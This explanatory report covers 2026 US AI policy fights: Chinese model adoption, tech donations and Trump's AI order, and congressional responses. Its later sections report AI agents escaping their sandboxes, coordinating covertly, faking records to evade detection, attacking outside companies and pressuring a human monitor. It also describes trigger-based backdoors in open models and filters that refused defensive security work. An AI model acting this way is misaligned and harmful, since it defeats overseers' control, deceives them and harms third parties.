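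*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, so the senators described the event correctly. It is harder to establish whether government unpredictability caused the refusals.

Most of the evidence suggests that it didn't:

- Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from cybersecurity tasks at its launch on June 9, three days before the directive, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that day.
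- Anthropic says it deliberately set the launch filters to catch many harmless requests, with a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model.
- Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told CSO, a security trade publication, that in his initial tests Fable 5 had passed routine incident-response and basic forensic work to the weaker Opus 4.8. This is very close to the problem Hugging Face ran into a month later.
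- Opus refused as well, although Commerce had never restricted it.

However, one piece of evidence suggests that officials may have made the refusals more frequent. The classifier that Anthropic added in June under pressure from them made Fable 5 stricter, and Hugging Face was using the model after that change. Anthropic could check this by running the same log through the filters from before June 12 and after June 30, but it has not published such a test.

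Anthropic may also have chosen its strict launch filters with officials in mind, since it had been working with them for weeks on the approach behind Trump's order. But the company had its own reasons for caution, and had already restricted the first Mythos model in April, before the order.

This example shows a problem with strict safeguards, which is different from the problem of unpredictable ones. If Congress had passed a clear, public law requiring filters like Fable 5's, Hugging Face would have met the same refusals, only more predictably. A fast way for defenders to prove who they are would have helped more. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It saw a second advantage in running a model locally, because the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. An American open-weight model of similar quality would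 have offered the same advantage.

In June, Sacks had told Anthropic to fix its jailbreak. He now wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security", according to Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need open models because attackers ignore guardrails. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, though his staff's experience supports it.

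### Price and fine-tuning

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the senators misidentified the main cause. He told Gioino that "cost and fine-tunability are the drivers of Chinese AI adoption". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Companies can fine-tune a model however they like once they have downloaded its weights, but can fine-tune a closed model only in the ways its provider allows.

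Open Chinese models were "60% to 90% cheaper" than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Justin Summerville of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models (Quartz, 2026). Companies pay by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4 model, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 cost businesses roughly $10 per million tokens that month, but that figure mixes input and output, so the comparison isn't exact.

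The companies that explained their choice mostly talked about money:

- DoorDash said it would keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analytics to Chinese open-weight models. Sataua (2026) traces this to a post on X in mid-July and presents it as a way to cut costs.
- Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, said that moving from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek cut the cost of running its product by 90%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.
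- Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a job that had previously run on Claude. Its technology chief told customers that they did not need ever-larger and more expensive models, as Nolan reported.
- Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and said that the result beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. This is a case of fine-tuning more than of saving money.

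None of these companies is reported to have mentioned the June 12 directive. Their silence isn't conclusive, because companies may prefer not to criticise the government in public. But some of the switching came too early for the directive to explain it. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, acknowledged in March that its agent ran on an earlier Kimi model.

DoorDash's division of labour also makes sense given what the models could do. DW wrote in July that Chinese labs were "just a few months" behind. Jonathan Zhun Qiu, an investor quoted by The Next Web in June, rated GLM-5.2 as comparable to Opus 4.7 but behind Opus 4.8 on coding, and both Opus models are weaker than Fable 5. A gap like that hardly matters for repetitive, high-volume work, but it matters more for hard problems. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that the Chinese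 models still weren't good enough for some companies.

Bresnick partly agreed with the senators. He said Trump's "helter-skelter approach" has a chilling effect on American industry and helps China present itself as the responsible country that gives the world cheap, open models. In his view, unpredictability makes an existing problem worse.

### Adoption before and after June 12

Two sets of figures cover American companies, and they give very different impressions of how far Chinese models have spread.

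On OpenRouter, Chinese models handled 4.5% of tokens in the first half of 2025. Quartz reported in July 2026 that American companies had sent Chinese models more than 30% of their tokens in every week since February 8, with a peak of 46%. Wallstreetcn's short report *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* puts the American companies' share at about 58% in its latest figures and 63% in the first week of July. The two peaks may differ because the reports count different customers, so it would be a mistake to treat the difference as a jump in June.

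Both reports show strong growth before the directive. According to Wallstreetcn, Chinese models overtook American ones among these customers in March. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week ending November 22, Chinese models led the platform's worldwide traffic for the 30th week in a row, so that run began in the week ending May 3, almost six weeks before Commerce acted. The 63% week came after Fable 5 returned to the market, and GLM-5.2 was also spreading quickly by then.

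OpenRouter's users are a poor sample of American businesses, because the service attracts developers who like to shop around. Token shares also overstate how much of companies' spending goes to cheaper models. If a company sends 60% of its tokens to models that cost a fifth as much as the alternative, those models account for only about 23% of its spending.

The second set comes from Ramp, a corporate card and expense company that can see which AI services its American customers pay for. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses payments to model-serving platforms, which offer many open and Chinese models, as a rough stand-in for the use of those models. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for these platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, 6.1% in July (*Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 6.4% in August (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). The share grew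 by about 0.26 percentage points a month up to June and 0.3 a month afterwards, so there is no visible break in the trend after the directive.

The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, the month of the shutdown, to 42.4%, and reached 43.8% in August. Most businesses that used model-serving platforms (93.2%) also paid Anthropic. They were adding cheap models to expensive ones, and the typical platform user spent about 23 times as much on AI per employee as the typical AI-buying business.

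The platforms in Ramp's measure also sell access to closed American models, which inflates the figure. The figure can also miss companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, because they may not pay a platform. Still, if the June events had set off a large migration, some sign of it should have appeared in Anthropic's numbers.

Fable 5 sold slowly after its return, making up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month back. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blames the price, though customers might have been wary of a model the government had already taken away once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release officials had also delayed, cost half as much and made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. That comparison supports Kharazian's explanation, but it is imperfect because OpenAI never had to take Sol away from people who were already using it.

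These monthly averages could easily hide a small effect of policy. Detecting it would require daily records of which models individual customers used. If policy mattered, customers who had tried Fable 5 between June 9 and 12 should have moved toward Chinese models faster than similar customers who had not. The effect should also be stronger abroad, because the directive targeted foreign nationals. And it should appear in Chinese models already on the market at an unchanged price, which would rule out the launch of GLM-5.2 as the cause. If cost is the main driver, usage should instead follow price changes and concentrate in routine, high-volume work.

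Ramp's index of what businesses actually pay for AI fell by 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. If Chinese models keep gaining customers as the gap between American and Chinese prices narrows, there will be stronger evidence that causes other than price are involved.

OpenRouter and the cloud companies have records like these, but the senators asked the administration about migration. Officials could have answered with an opinion, though they would have needed the companies' data to support it.

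### What running a model locally changes

The senators named censorship, espionage, theft of intellectual property and other supply-chain weaknesses as risks of Chinese AI. How serious these risks are depends heavily on who runs the model. A Chinese company's own website or online service receives every question and document its users submit, but someone who downloads the weights can run the same model on a computer in the United States without contacting the developer. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told AFP that companies can build on these models "without any connection to China".

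| Risk | On the Chinese company's service | On the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and theft of trade secrets | The company receives the user's data, and Beijing might obtain it | The developer receives nothing, unless the model or the software around it leaks data |
| Censorship | The company can filter answers and change the filter at any time | Bias from training remains, though fine-tuning may reduce it |
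| Supply chain | The company can alter or withdraw the model | The model stays the same, but may contain hidden flaws |

Hidden flaws are the hardest of these to rule out. A developer could train a model to behave normally except in certain circumstances, for example by writing insecure code when it recognises a particular customer's software. Anyone can inspect an open model's weights, but reading hundreds of billions of numbers will not reliably expose such a flaw. Testers would have to happen to recreate the circumstances that trigger it. The senators gave no example of such a flaw in a Chinese model. The danger grows when a company lets the model act as an agent with access to the internet and the company's internal systems, since a flawed agent could send data out even if the model runs on a computer in Ohio.

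"Theft of intellectual property" might also refer to the accusation that Chinese labs copied American models to build their own, which running the Chinese models locally does not address.

Many companies can't run the best models themselves. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs 744 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. An American cloud company can host the model, which keeps the data away from the Chinese developer. Nolan reports that Moonshot was discussing such arrangements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August. Bresnick worries most about startups short of money that feed sensitive data into foreign models without much scrutiny.

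He also pointed out that Beijing can be unpredictable. Chinese officials were reportedly already debating whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. They could not take back weights that an American company had downloaded, but they could stop Chinese labs from publishing the next version. A company like DoorDash would then still have a working model, but it would fall further behind its competitors' models every month.

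## What lay behind the charge that Trump was "too busy cashing in"?

Greg Casar made almost the opposite complaint on the date of the five senators' letter. The senators objected to sudden, unexplained interventions, while he thought Trump was barely intervening at all. "He took millions from AI billionaires," Casar wrote in a social media post quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He added that "in the wake of extremely dangerous AI cybersecurity problems", Trump "says he's set up 'voluntary' review that no one has seen". Casar called the president "asleep at the wheel" and "too busy cashing in to protect our jobs or national security".

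Casar made two factual claims, that Trump had taken the money and that nobody had seen the review, and implied that the money explained the inaction. He was right that the public had not seen the voluntary framework, although some companies had reportedly commented on a draft. He was also right about the millions, though little of the money seems to have gone to Trump himself. There is good evidence that the industry got Trump's order changed, but not that donations were the reason.

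### Who gave what

Common Dreams wrote that AI companies had donated to Trump's 2024 campaign but didn't give amounts. It was probably using "campaign" loosely, because federal law bars companies from donating to a presidential candidate's campaign and caps what individuals can give it. Most large political donations therefore go to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give them to the candidate. The biggest individual spender in the 2024 election was Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, who spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans, mostly through his own super PAC.

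Donations since then are easier to trace because Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, gave nearly a quarter of what the PAC raised between July 1 and December 22, 2025, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports the same donation. NOTUS lists Musk and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as donors in the first half of 2025. Musk gave a few weeks after falling out with Trump in public.

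Trump's inauguration fund received smaller gifts. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta had donated and that Amazon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to. This Is Tucson later confirmed Amazon's donation.

Technology companies promised their largest sums to the ballroom that Trump is building at the White House. A nonprofit, the Trust for the National Mall, manages the money, and campaign-finance limits and disclosure rules don't apply. The Wall Street Journal found that the trust's public filing left out the names of ten donors who had each given between $10 million and $25 million (Political Wire's *Trust Hides Names of Trump Ballroom Donors* (2026) quotes the article). Three days later, the Washington Post reported on a list of donors it had obtained. Political Wire's *Secret Documents Reveal Donors Behind Trump’s Ballroom* (2026) and Bishop's *Leaked list shows what Microsoft,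 Amazon and other tech giants are giving* (2026) repeat some of the amounts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave its share to settle a legal dispute over YouTube's suspension of Trump after the January 6 attack on the Capitol, according to Briefly's *See the list of donors funding Trump's new White House ballroom*.

| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc. | Greg Brockman (OpenAI) | $25 million | September 2025 | News Channel Nebraska |
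| | Elon Musk (xAI) | $5 million | June 2025 | NOTUS |
| | Marc Andreessen (investor) | $3 million | First half of 2025 | NOTUS |
| Inauguration | Meta | $1 million | By December 2024 | Fortune |
| | Amazon | $1 million | Planned in December 2024 | This Is Tucson |
| | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | $1 million, planned | December 2024 | Fortune |
| Ballroom | Nvidia | $25 million, committed | On the leaked list | Political Wire |
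| | Apple | $25 million, committed | On the leaked list | Political Wire |
| | Alphabet | $22 million | 2025 | Briefly |
| | Microsoft | $10 million, committed | On the leaked list | Bishop |
| | Amazon | $5 million, committed | On the leaked list | Bishop |

Tech Oversight Project's *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, attributes more than $126 million of the $333 million in ballroom money to the technology industry. That figure includes companies such as Apple, one of the largest donors, which isn't a leading developer of frontier models.

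Most of the ballroom figures leaked ten weeks after Casar's post, so he could not have used them. But Brockman's donation alone justified the word "millions".

"Cashing in" is harder to support, because it suggests personal profit. MAGA Inc. exists to influence elections, and the ballroom is part of the White House, though Trump gets the credit for it. Alphabet's payment is a borderline case, since it settled Trump's own dispute but went to the ballroom. This Is Tucson also reports the closest thing to a personal payment, the $40 million that Amazon's streaming service paid to license a documentary about Melania Trump. That was a commercial deal, and the figure alone doesn't show how much of the fee reached the Trumps.

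### How the order changed between May and June

The earliest reported version of the review was much stricter than the one Trump signed. According to an October letter from Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a plan in May for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. Under the plan, the government could have blocked a model if it found the risks unacceptable. Wallstreetcn's account of the letter says that the senators relied on press reports. According to those reports, executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the administration then made the review voluntary and narrowed its scope.

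Trump was due to sign a voluntary version of the AI executive order on May 21, which provided for up to 90 days of government access to a model. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured it. Trump called off the signing while technology executives were on their way to Washington for the ceremony.

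*Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) cites reports by Politico and other outlets that David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, surprising White House staff, who believed he supported the order. Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in March, worried that officials might one day make the review mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also called to argue against the order.

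Musk denied this and wrote that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all talked to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but doesn't establish who reached him before he decided. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the three men had persuaded the White House to drop the order, partly by winning over staff at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Sacks's role is well supported, but the claims about Musk and Zuckerberg rest on unnamed sources, and both sides have reasons to slant their accounts.

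Technology companies had also asked for a 14-day window, according to press reports that Pigman cites. The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days. Two officials told WIRED (*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*) that the administration had made few other substantive changes. People familiar with the discussions said Trump approved the order once he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

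Opinions differed on how much the industry had won. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the shorter window a minor win. He wrote that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Quartz reported that Sacks called the signed order "a game changer" because AI labs could comply without delaying their releases. The earlier change from a mandatory review to a voluntary one was probably the larger concession, because a company that can decline the review has less reason to care whether it lasts 30 days or 90.

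### Did donations buy the changes?

Most of the donations with known dates came before anyone outside Anthropic had reason to plan such an order. Brockman gave his $25 million seven months before the company announced Mythos. Amazon told Warren that it began discussing a ballroom donation with the fundraisers in August 2025 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Donors may have been buying general goodwill, which they could use for many purposes besides influencing the order. Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all had antitrust matters before the administration, and in December 2025 Warren, Blumenthal and other Democrats warned of a possible "quid-pro-quo exchange" over them (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Microsoft and Amazon also receive billions of dollars in federal contracts, according to GoLocalProv's *Trump Ballroom Donors Poised to Benefit from AI Plan They Helped Shape*.

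Some of the pressure may have been on the companies to give. Microsoft told Warren that a fundraiser had approached it about the ballroom, and a company with business before the administration might not have felt free to refuse.

Trump may not have needed donors to persuade him to oppose AI regulation. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay in May was that he "just hates regulation". He had scrapped Joe Biden's order on AI oversight on his first day back in office. Investors and executives may have given him money because they already liked his policies. But Musk's 2024 spending and some of the inauguration gifts came before that first day, so the dates don't show whether Trump's views or the money came first.

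The big donors fared worse than they should have if donations had decided policy. OpenAI, Brockman's company, supported the May order, but Trump dropped it. After he signed the June version, White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Amazon's stake in Anthropic did not protect that company from the June 12 directive, although Amazon's own chief executive had raised the alarm. By late June, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). In September, technology executives were publicly asking for regulation while Trump and Congress held back, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

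The restrictions on Anthropic could also reflect favouritism, with officials punishing a company they disliked. Kahn wrote in May that the government had scrutinised Anthropic's plans to widen access to Mythos more closely than OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5, an almost equally capable model. That would fit the idea that Brockman's money protected OpenAI, though any such protection had ended by late June.

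Some officials also had a security motive unrelated to donors. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* traces Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interest in AI policy partly to fears for the payment system, which grew after Mythos. WIRED reported that Bessent then helped revive the order after Trump shelved it.

Casar's charge is more convincing as a complaint about access. A few wealthy men could speak to the president around the time he was deciding whether to sign, and few people outside the industry could. Trump had also invited the ballroom donors to a private White House dinner in October 2025. But Sacks made the best-documented call, and his recent job as an adviser would explain his access without any donation. Voters don't seem to have been asking for a weaker review. Kahn cites a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to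 test AI models before release, though the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned it, campaigns on AI risk.

The White House does not appear to have answered Casar directly. In June its spokesperson Liz Huston described the order to WIRED as a "commonsense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, came closest to denying favouritism when she wrote in May that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". But she was rebuking a colleague who had suggested licensing AI models like drugs, not responding to a charge about donations.

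### The letter from Warren and Blumenthal

Warren and Blumenthal asked for records of the drafting in an October 5 letter to Bessent, Lutnick and other officials. Those records would show more than the dates of donations can. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on the letter the next morning. Warren's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, quotes the senators' accusation that the administration was "accommodating the interests of Big Tech CEOs" at the expense of safety and security.

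The senators traced the changes from the mandatory draft to the 30-day window and said each one followed objections from the industry. They also attacked the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies unveiled by the administration on September 29. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the unveiling, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The senators cited reports that Zuckerberg had played a central part in the accord and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had helped recruit other companies. Trump had called the accord morally binding, but Warren and Blumenthal answered that it could not replace legally binding rules.

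They set a deadline of October 19 and asked for:

- records of meetings and correspondence between technology companies and officials about Executive Order 14409, along with the successive drafts;
- a 31-item questionnaire that the National Cyber Director's office had reportedly sent to the industry, and the companies' replies;
- whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups, operators of critical infrastructure or academics;
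- which capabilities, risks and benchmarks the government's tests cover, and what happens when a model fails.

According to Wallstreetcn, the senators accuse officials of yielding to lobbying but don't tie any change to a particular donation. This charge is more careful than Casar's, and documents could test it. If dated drafts showed that officials removed the mandatory review just after meeting with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, that would be strong evidence of influence, particularly if the replies to the questionnaire used the same arguments. It would also complicate the explanation based on donations, because Anthropic would be among the companies that got what they wanted, shortly before the government forced its models offline. Private phone calls to Trump would probably leave much less of a record.

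### AI money on the Democratic side

Casar also urged his own party to reject campaign support from AI lobbyists. In a television interview that Common Dreams reported, he singled out Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation. He predicted that the group would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby whose super PAC has spent millions against some Democratic candidates. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) had made a similar request to Democratic members of Congress in a letter in April.

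Leading the Future shares some donors with MAGA Inc. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million, and Brockman and his wife also donated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The super PAC and its affiliates started 2026 with $49.6 million, according to federal filings. AI Money Watch, a project of the progressive group Demand Progress, puts the figure at $70 million, possibly because it counts a nonprofit arm that doesn't disclose its donors.

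AI Money Watch found that four of the five candidates Leading the Future had spent the most on by the time of Casar's interview were Democrats. Leading the Future had spent over $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois, Ben McAdams in Utah and Representative Ritchie Torres of New York. Jackson lost his primary and Bean won hers. The fifth candidate, James Kingston of Georgia, was a Republican.

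Casar told the interviewer that a clear stand for regulation could win over voters "even if it means we don't win over all the money". A Democrat who agreed with him could turn down a super PAC's endorsement and disown its advertisements, but could not stop it from buying them, because it doesn't need the candidate's permission.

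## What did House progressives and Bernie Sanders ask for?

While the five senators wanted officials to follow published rules when acting on AI, Casar and other House progressives were more worried about the companies. In August they asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their models had hacked other organisations, called for AI chief executives to testify under oath, and proposed taxing AI companies to pay for jobs. In September Casar joined Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, in proposing a bill to pause development of the most advanced models and permanently ban superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at most mental work.

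### The letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

Casar first called for a hearing on July 29, after Reuters reported that OpenAI's escaped agent had broken into a second technology company as well as Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm* identifies the second company as Modal Labs, whose technology chief said the model had exploited vulnerable code written by a customer.

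On August 10, a week after his post about Trump, Casar and Representative Doris Matsui of California wrote to both companies. Twenty-nine Democrats signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 of them also signed the one to Anthropic. They asked the companies to publish their logs, the detailed records of what the models had done, and to answer a long list of questions by August 24. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026) summarises what the members asked OpenAI:

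- how many times its models had reached the open internet from a training environment without permission;
- whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that this could happen;
- when the company could have stopped the incident;
- whether its models had tried to cheat or defeat other tests;
- whether any model had tried to undermine the company's ability to control or oversee future models.

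Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. The voluntary framework would be poorly suited to finding such tampering, because officials would need to know what happened during the model's training.

The questions for Anthropic were more specific to its three incidents. The members asked why the company's testing partner had failed to notice the incidents and what each model had been trying to achieve. They also asked about Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had "tried and failed" to get real money, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). The letter also cites a Guardian report on British tests in which an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source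 project and invented online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. On September 2, Casar called each reply "insufficient" and complained that neither company had released its logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). He gave them until September 15 to improve their replies.

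Rep. Greg Casar's second letter to OpenAI describes a much larger incident than the company had first disclosed. Citing newly released reports, Casar wrote that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents faked records to avoid detection, and none alerted a human. Agents first gained unauthorised access to the internet on May 26. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, according to documents from Casar's office, but the company let its evaluations continue both times. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 9, four days after the second warning.

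Casar had a different complaint about Anthropic, which he said had failed to fully answer most of the questions. The company reported three incidents in the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed, which makes them sound extremely rare. But it did not address Casar's question about how often models it uses internally had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. In his follow-up, Casar asked which models and what period the review covered, and whether Anthropic could now say there had been no other incidents.

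The demand for logs was the weaker part of his case, because the members wanted the companies to publish them, and a raw log of a successful attack can contain working attack code and stolen passwords. The companies could have offered an edited version or let congressional staff read the logs in private. They had less excuse for not answering when asked how many incidents there had been, since that number wouldn't help an attacker.

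### The request for public hearings

On the day he wrote to the companies, Casar also asked House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to schedule open hearings at once with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Companies can choose which parts of a letter to answer, but members at a hearing can press a witness on whatever he left out, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, led the letter to Johnson with Casar. Her office prepared it while she was on medical leave, according to the office's *Ramirez, Casar Lead Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026).

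Nineteen members signed, all Democrats. They wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. They asked for hearings on the causes of the incidents, any negligence by the companies, and the regulation needed to prevent a repeat, and they wanted independent experts to testify as well as executives (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026)). The signatories also called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and warned that hospitals and banks could be next.

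Johnson was an unlikely ally. Stanciuc notes that Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, when Altman was urging Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for new models. Johnson called the meeting very productive and spoke of a "light touch" framework. He does not appear to have scheduled the hearing that Casar and Ramirez wanted.

Some Republicans were willing to ask questions less publicly. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, joined Ramirez in asking OpenAI for a briefing on how its models had got past their safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner. *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, quotes them as saying that "safety, security, and innovation must coexist". A briefing can give members much of the same information as a hearing, but the company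 doesn't speak under oath and the public usually hears nothing. In September Sanders held a briefing for colleagues with outside experts, which didn't require Republican permission.

### Jobs and privacy

The letter to Johnson warned that AI could endanger security and displace millions of workers. Three days earlier, Casar had introduced a bill to address job losses with Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. Their AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies to fund a Work Protection Administration, modelled on the public employment programmes of the 1930s. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions and others to create jobs in areas such as house building and child care. The tax rate would increase if unemployment rose.

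An AI company would pay tax on the value of the tokens it sold or on its revenue from AI products, whichever was higher. A developer that gives away an open-weight model may have no sales to tax. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company running such a model would pay instead, but only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs.

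This rule could be hard to enforce, since a company that freezes hiring after installing an AI model can give many other reasons for the freeze. The bill could also make Chinese models more attractive by widening the price gap that already draws American companies to them. A business that used AI without cutting jobs would pay no tax on an open-weight model it ran itself, but would probably pay part of the tax on Claude or GPT through higher prices.

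Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that it carries little risk because the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job losses prove wrong. But the tax is on sales, not layoffs, so it could still raise substantial revenue if AI companies sell a lot to businesses that keep all their staff.

Casar's other August plans concerned surveillance and privacy. Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) reports that he wanted to refuse to renew some of the government's warrantless surveillance powers unless Congress reformed them. He also wanted to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need legal authority to collect. AI makes such data more useful because a model can search millions of records that no team of analysts would have time to read. Casar hoped for Republican support because hardline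 conservatives had worked with progressives on surveillance before.

### Sanders's letter to the companies

In an August 10 letter, Sanders (2026) went further than the House members and asked Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to pause AI development. He included Meta because it had since reported that its own models had escaped its control.

Sanders mainly argued that the companies had already promised to stop if development became too dangerous, and he wrote that "that moment is here." He quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause if its ability to build more powerful models outran its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta had said it would stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI had said it would halt development at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

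Each company defines its own conditions for stopping and judges whether its models meet them. Sanders cited the July incidents, the use of AI to create new viruses and a remark by the head of the CIA that AI models were "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He did not compare any model with the companies' written criteria, so he did not show that the conditions had been met. He also could not make the companies keep their promises. He ended by warning that the Senate would act if they did not.

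### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on September 3 and released the full text on September 23. MeriTalk, a technology news site, reported that Sanders had introduced the bill on September 3, but his office still called it "forthcoming" that day in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres.

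The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI on a par with people. If he was right, the bill's low threshold might have outlawed a product that had just gone on sale.

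The sponsors seem to have set a higher threshold before publishing the text. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A court or regulator would still have to decide which tasks count and whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert. That is a serious problem for a law with prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids.

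A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that directly, so regulators would need to look for lesser abilities that might lead to it. The bill calls these "precursor characteristics", and they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

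Reports differ on what would happen to a model that had one of these capabilities. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans such systems, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the regulator to watch. The difference matters because some existing models would probably fail a strict test. Casar had just accused OpenAI's agents of faking records to avoid detection. The September 3 summary supports the milder reading, since it says the regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

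**The pause.** Work on "advanced" AI would stop as soon as the bill became law. The bill uses a compute threshold, a cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and sets it at 10^25. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

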